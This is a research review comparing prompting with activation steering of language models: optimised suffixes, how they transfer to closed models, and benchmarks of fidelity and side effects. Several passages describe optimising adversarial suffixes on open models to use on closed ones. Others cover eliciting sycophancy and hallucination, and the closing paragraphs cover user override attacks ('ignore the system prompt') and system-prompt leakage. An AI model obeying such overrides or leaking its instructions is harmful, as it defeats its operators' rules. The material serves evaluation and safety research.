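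A more useful question is how close a prompt can get to a steering vector's effect, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work. Prompts can be listed one by one, but that doesn't answer the question. Fractions can be listed too, and a random point on a line is almost surely not a fraction, yet there are fractions as close to it as we like.

Prompts of limited length can't thoroughly cover the space of activations. Suppose an activation has 2,000 numbers, and each can be low or high. There are about $10^{602}$ combinations, but only about $10^{102}$ prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000. Prompts must be about 118 tokens long before there are as many prompts as combinations. But activations don't spread evenly over the space, so we can't tell from these counts how far a particular steered activation is from the nearest activation a prompt can produce.

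The distances in the persona test are also hard to interpret. Mishra and colleagues compared them with the near-zero distances for natural activations, which is the right comparison for an exact match. The distance between two wordings of the same instruction, as in Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments, would be a better reference for a near match.

As the discussion of non-identifiability showed, a prompt could produce text similar to a steered model's even if its activations are far from the steered ones. In a preliminary test, Mishra and colleagues put a steered reply in the prompt and told Llama to copy it. Llama copied it word for word, but its activations still differed from the steered ones.

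Prompts can differ from each other in the same way. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed and McCabe, 2023) reports unreadable strings of tokens that produce similar behaviour to ordinary prompts. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), a follow-up by other researchers, cites evidence that machine-made prompts often take different paths through a model's activations than comparable natural text does.

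Mishra and colleagues sometimes claim more than their theorem proves, for example that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour. They also present the theorem as a reason to doubt Bigelow and colleagues' account, which treats examples in a prompt and steering as two ways of changing the same belief. The theorem does show that the two methods can't produce identical activations. But Bigelow and colleagues' equation predicts how often a model gives an answer, and it can be accurate even if the activations never match.

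*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) counts a score for a model's output as reachable if some prompt gets within a chosen tolerance of it. The tolerance is needed because prompts can produce only a countable set of formality scores, so they may be unable to produce a score of exactly one third. In the paper's formality test, the tolerance was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In one experiment, three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters wrote stories of a requested formality and were told after each attempt whether the story was too formal or too casual. With five examples in the first prompt, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B could reach the whole range of formality within five turns from at least 90% of the conversation openings. SmolLM3 3B couldn't, and none of the three could without the examples.

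A model that can reach every level may still miss the one requested. In a separate test with no examples and a single turn, even Qwen3 14B missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. The models were small, so these figures probably understate what prompts can do with a current commercial model.

*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. This worked at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that were most likely to begin with. Prompts of four tokens or fewer were enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. The result shows that a prompt can produce an output even when its initial probability is low, although controlling one token is much easier than controlling a whole reply.

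### Searching for a text that matches the steered activations

Akar tested whether a near match is good enough. The method, ActGCG, looks for a suffix, a short string of tokens placed after the user's prompt. In a chat model, the template adds a few fixed tokens between the user's prompt and the reply. Akar added a steering vector at these tokens in four layers and recorded the resulting activations as the target. The best suffix $s$ for a prompt $x$ is the one that minimises

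$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{p} \big\lVert a_{\ell,p}(x, s) - t_{\ell,p} \big\rVert^2$$

where $t_{\ell,p}$ is the target at layer $\ell$ and template token $p$, and $a_{\ell,p}(x,s)$ is the activation there when the suffix follows the prompt and nobody adds a vector.

The search starts with a suffix of 20 x's. At each of 250 steps, it uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tries several hundred suffixes that each change one token, and keeps the best.

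For the German experiment, Akar built the vector from German questions and answers minus their English counterparts. The test used 30 English prompts, each with its own suffix, and a language detector checked whether the replies were in German. On Gemma 2 2B, the suffixes produced German replies to 86.7% of the prompts, compared with 90.0% when Akar added the vector at the same template tokens, a difference of one reply. The suffixes reached 96.7% on Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B and 100% on Llama 3.2 3B, but Akar didn't measure the vector's success rate on these models.

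These are measures of intent fidelity, since the goal was to get replies in German. Akar compared how often the suffix and the vector produced German replies, not whether their replies were similar. The detector also doesn't measure whether the answers were correct, although Akar rejected repetitive text.

On Gemma, targeting the activations worked better than two alternatives. The first, searching for suffixes that would make the model begin with a fixed German sentence, succeeded on 36.7% of prompts. The second, an earlier method that uses cosine similarity to match only the steering vector's direction, reached 53.3% at the same template tokens.

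Akar also measured how much restricting the search to real tokens worsens the match. In one version, the search could replace the 20 tokens with any vectors, including ones that correspond to no real token. These "soft" suffixes matched the target more closely than any real text did. At a steering strength of 1, they produced German replies to 96.7% of the prompts on Gemma, compared with 53.3% for real suffixes. When Akar replaced each soft token with the nearest real one, none of the replies were in German.

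However, suffixes that matched the vector more closely sometimes did worse. At a strength of 2 on Qwen3 1.7B, soft suffixes succeeded on 70.0% of prompts and real suffixes on 96.7%. Many of the failures were empty replies, and Akar suspects the vector was too strong. If so, the real suffixes may have done better because they imitated it less closely.

Akar also turned the suffixes back into a steering vector. For each of the 30 prompts, Akar subtracted the activations without the suffix from those with it, then averaged the differences. Adding this average at a strength of 2 produced German replies to 80.0% of the same prompts. The suffixes evidently had a shared effect that a single vector can capture.

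All this concerns a limited form of steering, because Akar's target included the vector only at the template tokens, whereas Mishra and colleagues add it at every token. A suffix can't match steering at every token because it comes after the user's prompt and can't affect the activations there. Akar therefore also optimised a prefix, which can affect them. At a strength of 2, a prefix succeeded on 60.0% of prompts when the target covered only the template tokens and on 33.3% when it also covered the prompt. The drop is consistent with the theorem, though a weaker search could also explain it.

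The thesis doesn't report how often the model answers in German when the prompt simply asks it to, which is the comparison that would matter most to a user. Akar used "Please answer in German" only as a starting point for the search, in place of the row of x's. From that start, the final success rates were the same on two models and slightly lower on the other two. The search could replace any of the words, so these results don't show how well the plain instruction works. It may well be as effective as the optimised suffix. The experiment is therefore better evidence that text can imitate a vector than that anyone should use this method to get German replies.

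Akar also tested a second behaviour, refusal, and the suffixes matched the steering vector less well there.

### Moving a prompt from an open model to a closed one

Finding a suffix requires full access to a model, because the search uses the steered activations as its target and needs the weights to compute gradients. Anyone can then paste the suffix into a chat window. Using the method on a closed model means running the search on an open one and hoping that the suffix transfers.

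A suffix that works for only one prompt isn't much use for this purpose. Akar therefore optimised a single suffix on 20 prompts together and tested it on 30 new ones. Akar then tested the same suffix on other models, using the original 20 prompts. The table shows the percentage of replies in German.

| Model used for the search | Original prompts | New prompts | Original prompts on other models |
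|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.0 | 73.3 | Gemma 1.1 2B: 65.0; Gemma 2 9B: 5.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 95.0 | 80.0 | Qwen2.5 1.5B: 95.0; Qwen3 4B: 60.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.0 | 96.7 | Llama 3.2 1B: 95.0 |

The suffixes worked fairly well on new prompts but less reliably on other models. The suffix from Gemma 2 2B worked for only one prompt out of 20 on the 9-billion-parameter model in the same family. Akar didn't try a large commercial model from another company, which would be a harder test.

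Readable text transferred much better. Halfway through a new search on Gemma 2 2B, Akar had GPT-5.5 rewrite the suffix as coherent text of the same length, then continued the search from there. The resulting suffix succeeded on 96.7% of new prompts, up from 73.3%. On Gemma 2 9B, it succeeded on all 30 new prompts, and rewriting with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B also led to 100%. But rewriting only at the end of the search reduced the success rate on Gemma 2 2B to 70.0% with GPT-5.5 and to zero with Llama.

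Akar found no clear difference in how closely the activations matched at the end, with or without rewriting, so the gain must have another source. Perhaps the rewritten suffix asked for German in words that any of the models could understand, while the original relied on quirks of Gemma 2 2B. *Evil twins are not that evil* cites earlier work with a similar pattern, in which the machine-made prompts that transferred best contained more English words. If this explanation is right, the suffix transfers well because it has become more like an ordinary instruction.

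Prompts optimised for accuracy also transfer unevenly between models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took prompts optimised for chess puzzles on one model and used them unchanged on others. Performance improved in 31 of 49 model pairs, got worse in 16 and stayed the same in two. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) optimised prompts on DeepSeek-V3 and found that they usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, but by less. In a few cases, the optimised prompts did worse than the prompts the search started from.

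Differences in how models use a prompt may explain some of this. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) compared 11 models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. It measured how strongly each model favoured "yes" and how much removing one sentence from the prompt changed that preference. For pairs of an open and a closed model, the open model's preference explained a median of 67% of the variation in the closed model's, but the figure for the effects of removing a sentence was only 40%. Two models can therefore agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the prompt, so a prompt tuned to one model may emphasise the wrong parts for another.

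### What steering can tell an outside tester

Suppose researchers steer an open model and it starts flattering its users. Someone testing a closed model may want to know whether a prompt could cause the same behaviour there. The experiment shows that the open model can produce flattery when someone edits its activations. As Mishra and colleagues argue, this doesn't establish that any prompt would have the same effect, even on the open model. They recommend reporting success with steering and success with prompts separately, instead of treating one as evidence of the other.

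Their theorem also doesn't show that the closed model is safe from such prompts, because it only rules out identical activations, and a tester cares about what the model writes. Akar's suffixes produced German replies without matching the steered activations exactly, and other prompts might produce a behaviour through quite different activations. A failed attempt to steer a model doesn't show that it is safe either, because the vector may have been poor.

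Steering can still help a tester decide what to look for. If a vector produces an unexpected behaviour in an open model, the tester can write instructions and examples aimed at that behaviour and try them on the closed model. Any evidence about the closed model then comes from its own replies.

The tester can also estimate how many prompts to try. Cheng and colleagues divide the possible scores into $N$ bands and draw prompts at random from a chosen source. To have a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ of reaching every band that a share $p$ or more of the source's prompts would reach, the number of prompts $m$ must be at least $N$ and satisfy

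$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta / N)}{\log(1 - p)}$$

With ten bands, 95% confidence and $p$ = 5%, the tester needs 104 prompts. For behaviours that only one prompt in a thousand produces, the number rises to 5,296. The guarantee applies only to the chosen source. A sample of ordinary requests would almost never include a 20-token string like the ones Akar found, so the tester could try thousands of prompts and still miss one that works.

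## Which comes closer to the intended behaviour, prompting or activation steering?

A user who wants formal letters cares whether the letters are formal and make sense, whichever method produced them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering by these standards, and prompting did best. Better-trained steering methods have since closed the gap on some small models, but they still tend to do more damage to the rest of the answer than prompting does.

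### The AxBench comparison

In AxBench, a model has to answer an ordinary request while working in an unrelated concept. For example, it might have to give programming advice that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. A model judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept ($C$), addressing the request ($I$) and reading fluently ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

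or 0 if any of the three is 0. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A fluent, helpful answer that leaves out the concept gets 0, and so does one that mentions the bridge in every sentence and ignores the question.

For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five requests, and tested it on five others. For prompting, they had a language model write one prompt per concept and used it without tuning. The table gives the average scores over two layers in each model.

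| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Best fine-tuning method | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Best trained steering direction | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to break activations down into thousands of features, each with its own direction. The last row shows the results of adding the direction of the feature whose label matches the concept.

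These scores, like the other comparisons of prompting and steering below, measure intent fidelity, not how closely a prompt reproduces a vector's effect. On the 9-billion-parameter model, a prompt that faithfully imitated the difference-of-means vector would also score about 0.24, so a prompt that scores 1.07 must produce quite different text.

The difference of means was much better at recognising concepts than at producing them. It ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time, the best result of any method. This supports the earlier warning that a direction that detects a style may not make a model write in it.

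Badly matched training examples are unlikely to be the main reason the difference of means did poorly on AxBench. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers that contained the concept, while Gemma wrote the others, in response to different requests, so the vector may have captured differences in author and topic as well as the concept. *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, an October 2026 evaluation, used the same kind of concepts, but in each pair one model wrote both answers to the same request. On Gemma 2 2B, the difference of means still raised the concept score by only 0.31 points out of 2, compared with 0.96 for a prompt.

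### What better training changed

Computing a steering vector as a difference of means ignores how adding the vector changes what the model writes. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead trained vectors on pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept and one without. Training adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the answer with the concept more likely than the other, while removing its direction from the activations favours the answer without the concept. They varied the steering strength at random during training, which helps the vector work at more than one strength.

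On Gemma 2 2B, a vector trained this way scored higher than the prompt at one layer (0.756 to 0.698) and lower at the other (0.606 to 0.731). On Gemma 2 9B, the vector's better result was 0.892, compared with 1.075 for the prompt. On Gemma 3 27B, with fewer concepts and longer answers, the vector scored 1.269 and the prompt 1.547.

Much of the original gap came from how researchers had trained the vectors. AxBench included a vector trained to make answers with the concept more likely, and that vector scored 0.02 at one layer of the 9B model. Wu, Yu and colleagues used the same basic objective with random strengths and a thorough search for good settings, and their vector scored 0.79.

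Later, Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer replacement models, which learn from prompted answers, outscored prompting on both Gemma 2 models. But such methods need dozens of training examples for every concept, while prompting needs none. Prompting's score is also easy to reproduce. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) used new prompts written by GPT-4o mini, averaging 93 tokens, and scored 1.079 on Gemma 2 9B, almost the same as the original 1.075.

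*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) trains one network on about 16,000 concepts instead of training separately for each. The network can then steer towards concepts it hasn't seen. Its effect may depend more on the language of the request than a prompt's does. In the October 2026 evaluation, the network raised the concept score on Gemma 2 2B by 1.06 points for English requests, but by only 0.47 for requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A prompt raised the score by 0.96 and 1.03 points, respectively.

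*Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines after all. The paper tests each feature at 20 strengths and keeps the highest-rated one, while the prompt has no setting to adjust. Choosing the best of 20 results favours steering unless the final score comes from requests that weren't used to choose the strength, as it did in AxBench.

Most of the models in these studies have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and current commercial models follow instructions far better. In AxBench, the score for prompting rose by half between the 2B and the 9B model, while the score for difference-of-means steering didn't improve. The published comparisons therefore probably understate how well prompting works on commercial models. Steering might improve on larger models too, but few researchers outside the companies that build them can test it.

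### Broad traits and exact words

Prompting's advantage also depends on how specific the request is. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested requests at three levels. For enthusiasm, the levels were:

1. **What to express.** The answer should be enthusiastic.
2. **How to express it.** The answer should show enthusiasm through celebratory emphasis.
3. **Which words to use.** The answer should include the word "hooray".

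They wrote eight concepts at each level for each of three areas: sentiment, personality and features of language such as redundancy. They built the vectors from 70 pairs of answers per concept, keeping the wording within each pair as similar as possible. GPT-4.1 mini scored the results as in AxBench, but on a scale from 0 to 4. The table averages the overall scores across the three areas and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

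| Method | What to express | How to express it | Which words to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Written instruction | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Instruction with three example pairs | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference of means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| Vector trained on preferences | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

The last row uses the training method of Wu, Yu and colleagues. For broad traits, both vectors did about as well as a written instruction but worse than an instruction with examples. But on Gemma 2 9B, steering with the difference of means made the model express autonomy and other broad personality traits more strongly than either prompt did, with a concept score of 3.16 compared with 2.57 and 2.71.

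Xu and colleagues conclude that steering falls substantially behind prompting at both of the more specific levels. In their averages, however, the difference of means does as well at the second level as at the first, and falls somewhat behind there only because prompting improves. Its performance collapses only when the answer has to contain particular words. Increasing the steering strength often didn't help, even when it made the answers worse in other ways.

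One reason may be that a broad trait can show in almost any sentence, so activation steering, which applies the same push at every token, has many chances to work. To include "hooray", the model has to produce that word at a suitable point, and a constant push helps little with the timing. An instruction puts the word in the context, where the model can copy it.

This could also explain part of AxBench's result. Its concepts came from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features, and Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that these labels often describe particular words or tokens rather than broader ideas. Steering would probably have scored better on a benchmark of traits such as formality.

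### Does steering lack knowledge?

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, propose a different distinction. They compared steering and prompting on 50 behaviours with Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt was a single sentence, such as "You are" followed by a description of the character. The steering vector was the difference between one layer's mean activations on 100 examples with prompts that encouraged the behaviour and 100 with prompts that discouraged it. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

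| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak's explanation is that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. To sound like Curie, a model has to mention her work at suitable moments, and a vector that makes it generally more like her doesn't provide those details.

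Like the vector, the prompt "You are Marie Curie" contains no facts about radium. The model learned those facts in training, and the name helps it retrieve them. A more accurate explanation is that the vector is worse at retrieving the right knowledge. This fits how a prompt works inside the model, since attention heads can return to the name whenever it becomes relevant.

Either version has trouble explaining the formatting results. Steering often did worse than the prompt at writing in capital letters, which requires no biographical knowledge, although it worked well for double spacing. Writing "hooray", another failure, requires no special knowledge either. The need for specific output seems to explain these failures better. It may also explain much of the failure on public figures, because a convincing imitation of Curie requires many specific details.

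To separate the two explanations, one could put a short biography of Curie in the context, without telling the model to imitate her, and then add the vector. The score should rise sharply if the main problem is missing knowledge, but most of the gap should remain if the problem is turning a general push into specific words.

Steering's 2.9-point lead on personality traits doesn't make up for the poorer quality of its replies, which the trait ratings didn't measure. Across all behaviours, steered replies scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted ones scored around 80 and 88. Bas and Novak tested strengths up to 20, and coherence approached zero at the high end, so these averages may include settings too strong for practical use. They also steered every behaviour at layer 15, which may suit personality better than formatting.

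### The cost in coherence and capability

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can change its style and still answer correctly. It used Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Given a request such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates contrasting examples, finds sparse autoencoder features that distinguish them, and changes the values of those features. The study applied 14 styles to 171 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini rated the models' written reasoning for style and coherence. Both ratings in the table are out of 5.

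| Model and method | Style | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no style request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, no style request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
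| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. It preserved quality, but partly because it changed so little. On the 70B model, asking for a style raised the style score by only 0.02. Some styles had no room to improve, since answers to academic questions are already professional and analytical. Humour, which scored 1.0 before steering, had plenty of room. Auto Steer made the 8B model much funnier but lowered its accuracy on the academic questions to 32.2%.

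Some of the lost accuracy may come from formatting, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't mark its final choice in the required way. The results also apply more to sparse autoencoder features than to steering in general. In AxBench, those features scored far below the best trained steering direction, so a well-trained direction might reduce accuracy less.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* makes a broader comparison, covering 23 methods on the two Gemma 2 models and testing the adjustable ones at several strengths. It measures 11 possible side effects, including losses in fluency, knowledge, mathematics and resistance to harmful requests, and averages them with equal weight. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the best prompting method without a larger average side effect.

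The methods that beat prompting on AxBench also have side effects. On Gemma 2 2B, Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method raised the concept score by 1.31 points, compared with 0.96 for the prompt, but it lowered the score for relevance to the request by 0.48 points, compared with 0.11 for the prompt. A user who needs the concept to be unmistakable might accept that loss. The average gives equal weight to losses in mathematics and fluency, which would make little sense for someone who uses the model only to write letters.

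In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) set a limit on the acceptable loss on three standard benchmarks and asked how much steering it allowed. The experiments applied Contrastive Activation Addition to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, testing seven behaviours in both directions, for a total of 56 cases. For each case, Raj chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping the estimated loss within the limit, then checked the choice on new questions.

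With a limit of 1 percentage point, the best choice in 32 of the 56 cases was not to steer. Of the other 24, only nine still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did so, and with 5 points, only three more did. So few cases passed at 1 point partly because Raj required the whole margin of error to stay within the limit, and more might have passed in a larger test.

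Choosing a steering strength that protected some abilities didn't protect others. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems, which Raj hadn't used to choose the strength, fell by an average of 10.2 points. The test had only 64 questions, so the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Raj didn't test prompts, so we can't tell from these results whether prompting would have reduced accuracy less than steering did.

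### Where steering keeps an advantage

The clearest convenience of steering is that users can adjust its strength by any amount. The best evidence that people notice these adjustments comes from *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026). They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model towards six emotions at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35, and had 190 people rate the texts from 0 to 7.

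From the lowest to the highest steering strength, the average rating rose from 0.75 to 4.86 for disgust and from 0.85 to 4.80 for fear. Anger and sadness rose less. Joy peaked at 4.63 but fell to 3.83 at the highest strength, while surprise hardly changed. Texts steered towards anger also seemed more disgusted and sad to readers, although an automatic classifier mostly missed such overlaps. Beyond a strength of about 0.15, the texts became harder to understand, so quality was noticeably lower over more than half of the tested range.

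Diallo and colleagues argue that prompts lack this kind of fine control, but they compared steered texts only with unsteered ones. Their study shows that readers can perceive graded steering, but it did not test whether prompting for "slightly disgusted" or "extremely disgusted" text would have worked as well. Zhou and colleagues' calibrated descriptions suggest that prompts can also produce graded results, after some preparation.

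Steering may also produce behaviours that a prompt fails to bring out. Models often don't follow instructions to behave badly, and steering doesn't depend on their following instructions. Bas and Novak report that scores for hallucination (made-up facts) were more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting. However, they used a weak, one-sentence prompt for the comparison, and built the vector from examples with longer prompts that encouraged the behaviour. Raj found that in open-ended answers, steering towards hallucination raised its average score from 1.86 to about 2.08 out of 4, but so did steering away from it. Some of the extra errors may therefore come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction of the vector.

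The evidence is better for sycophancy. Raj's average sycophancy score for open-ended answers was 1.35 when steering against sycophancy, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steering towards it. These results show that the vector can reduce or increase sycophancy, but without a prompt for comparison they don't show that a vector is necessary.

A steering vector is also harder for a user to override than a system prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules about what a model must leave out of its answers. They enforced each rule with either a system prompt or a vector that steered the model away from the forbidden content, then had the user tell the model to ignore the system prompt. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the system prompt scored 0.43 out of 2 in its better placement, and the vector scored 0.87. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.28 and 0.73.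 Prompting did worse on the larger model, probably because a model that is better at following instructions is also more likely to obey the user's override.

Without an attack, prompts kept a concept out of the answer better than vectors did. Prompts also resisted a different attack, in which the user fills the context with examples of answers that break the rule. On the 12B model, a system prompt placed after the user's message resisted this attack about as well as the vector did, but the model was then prone to revealing the system prompt.
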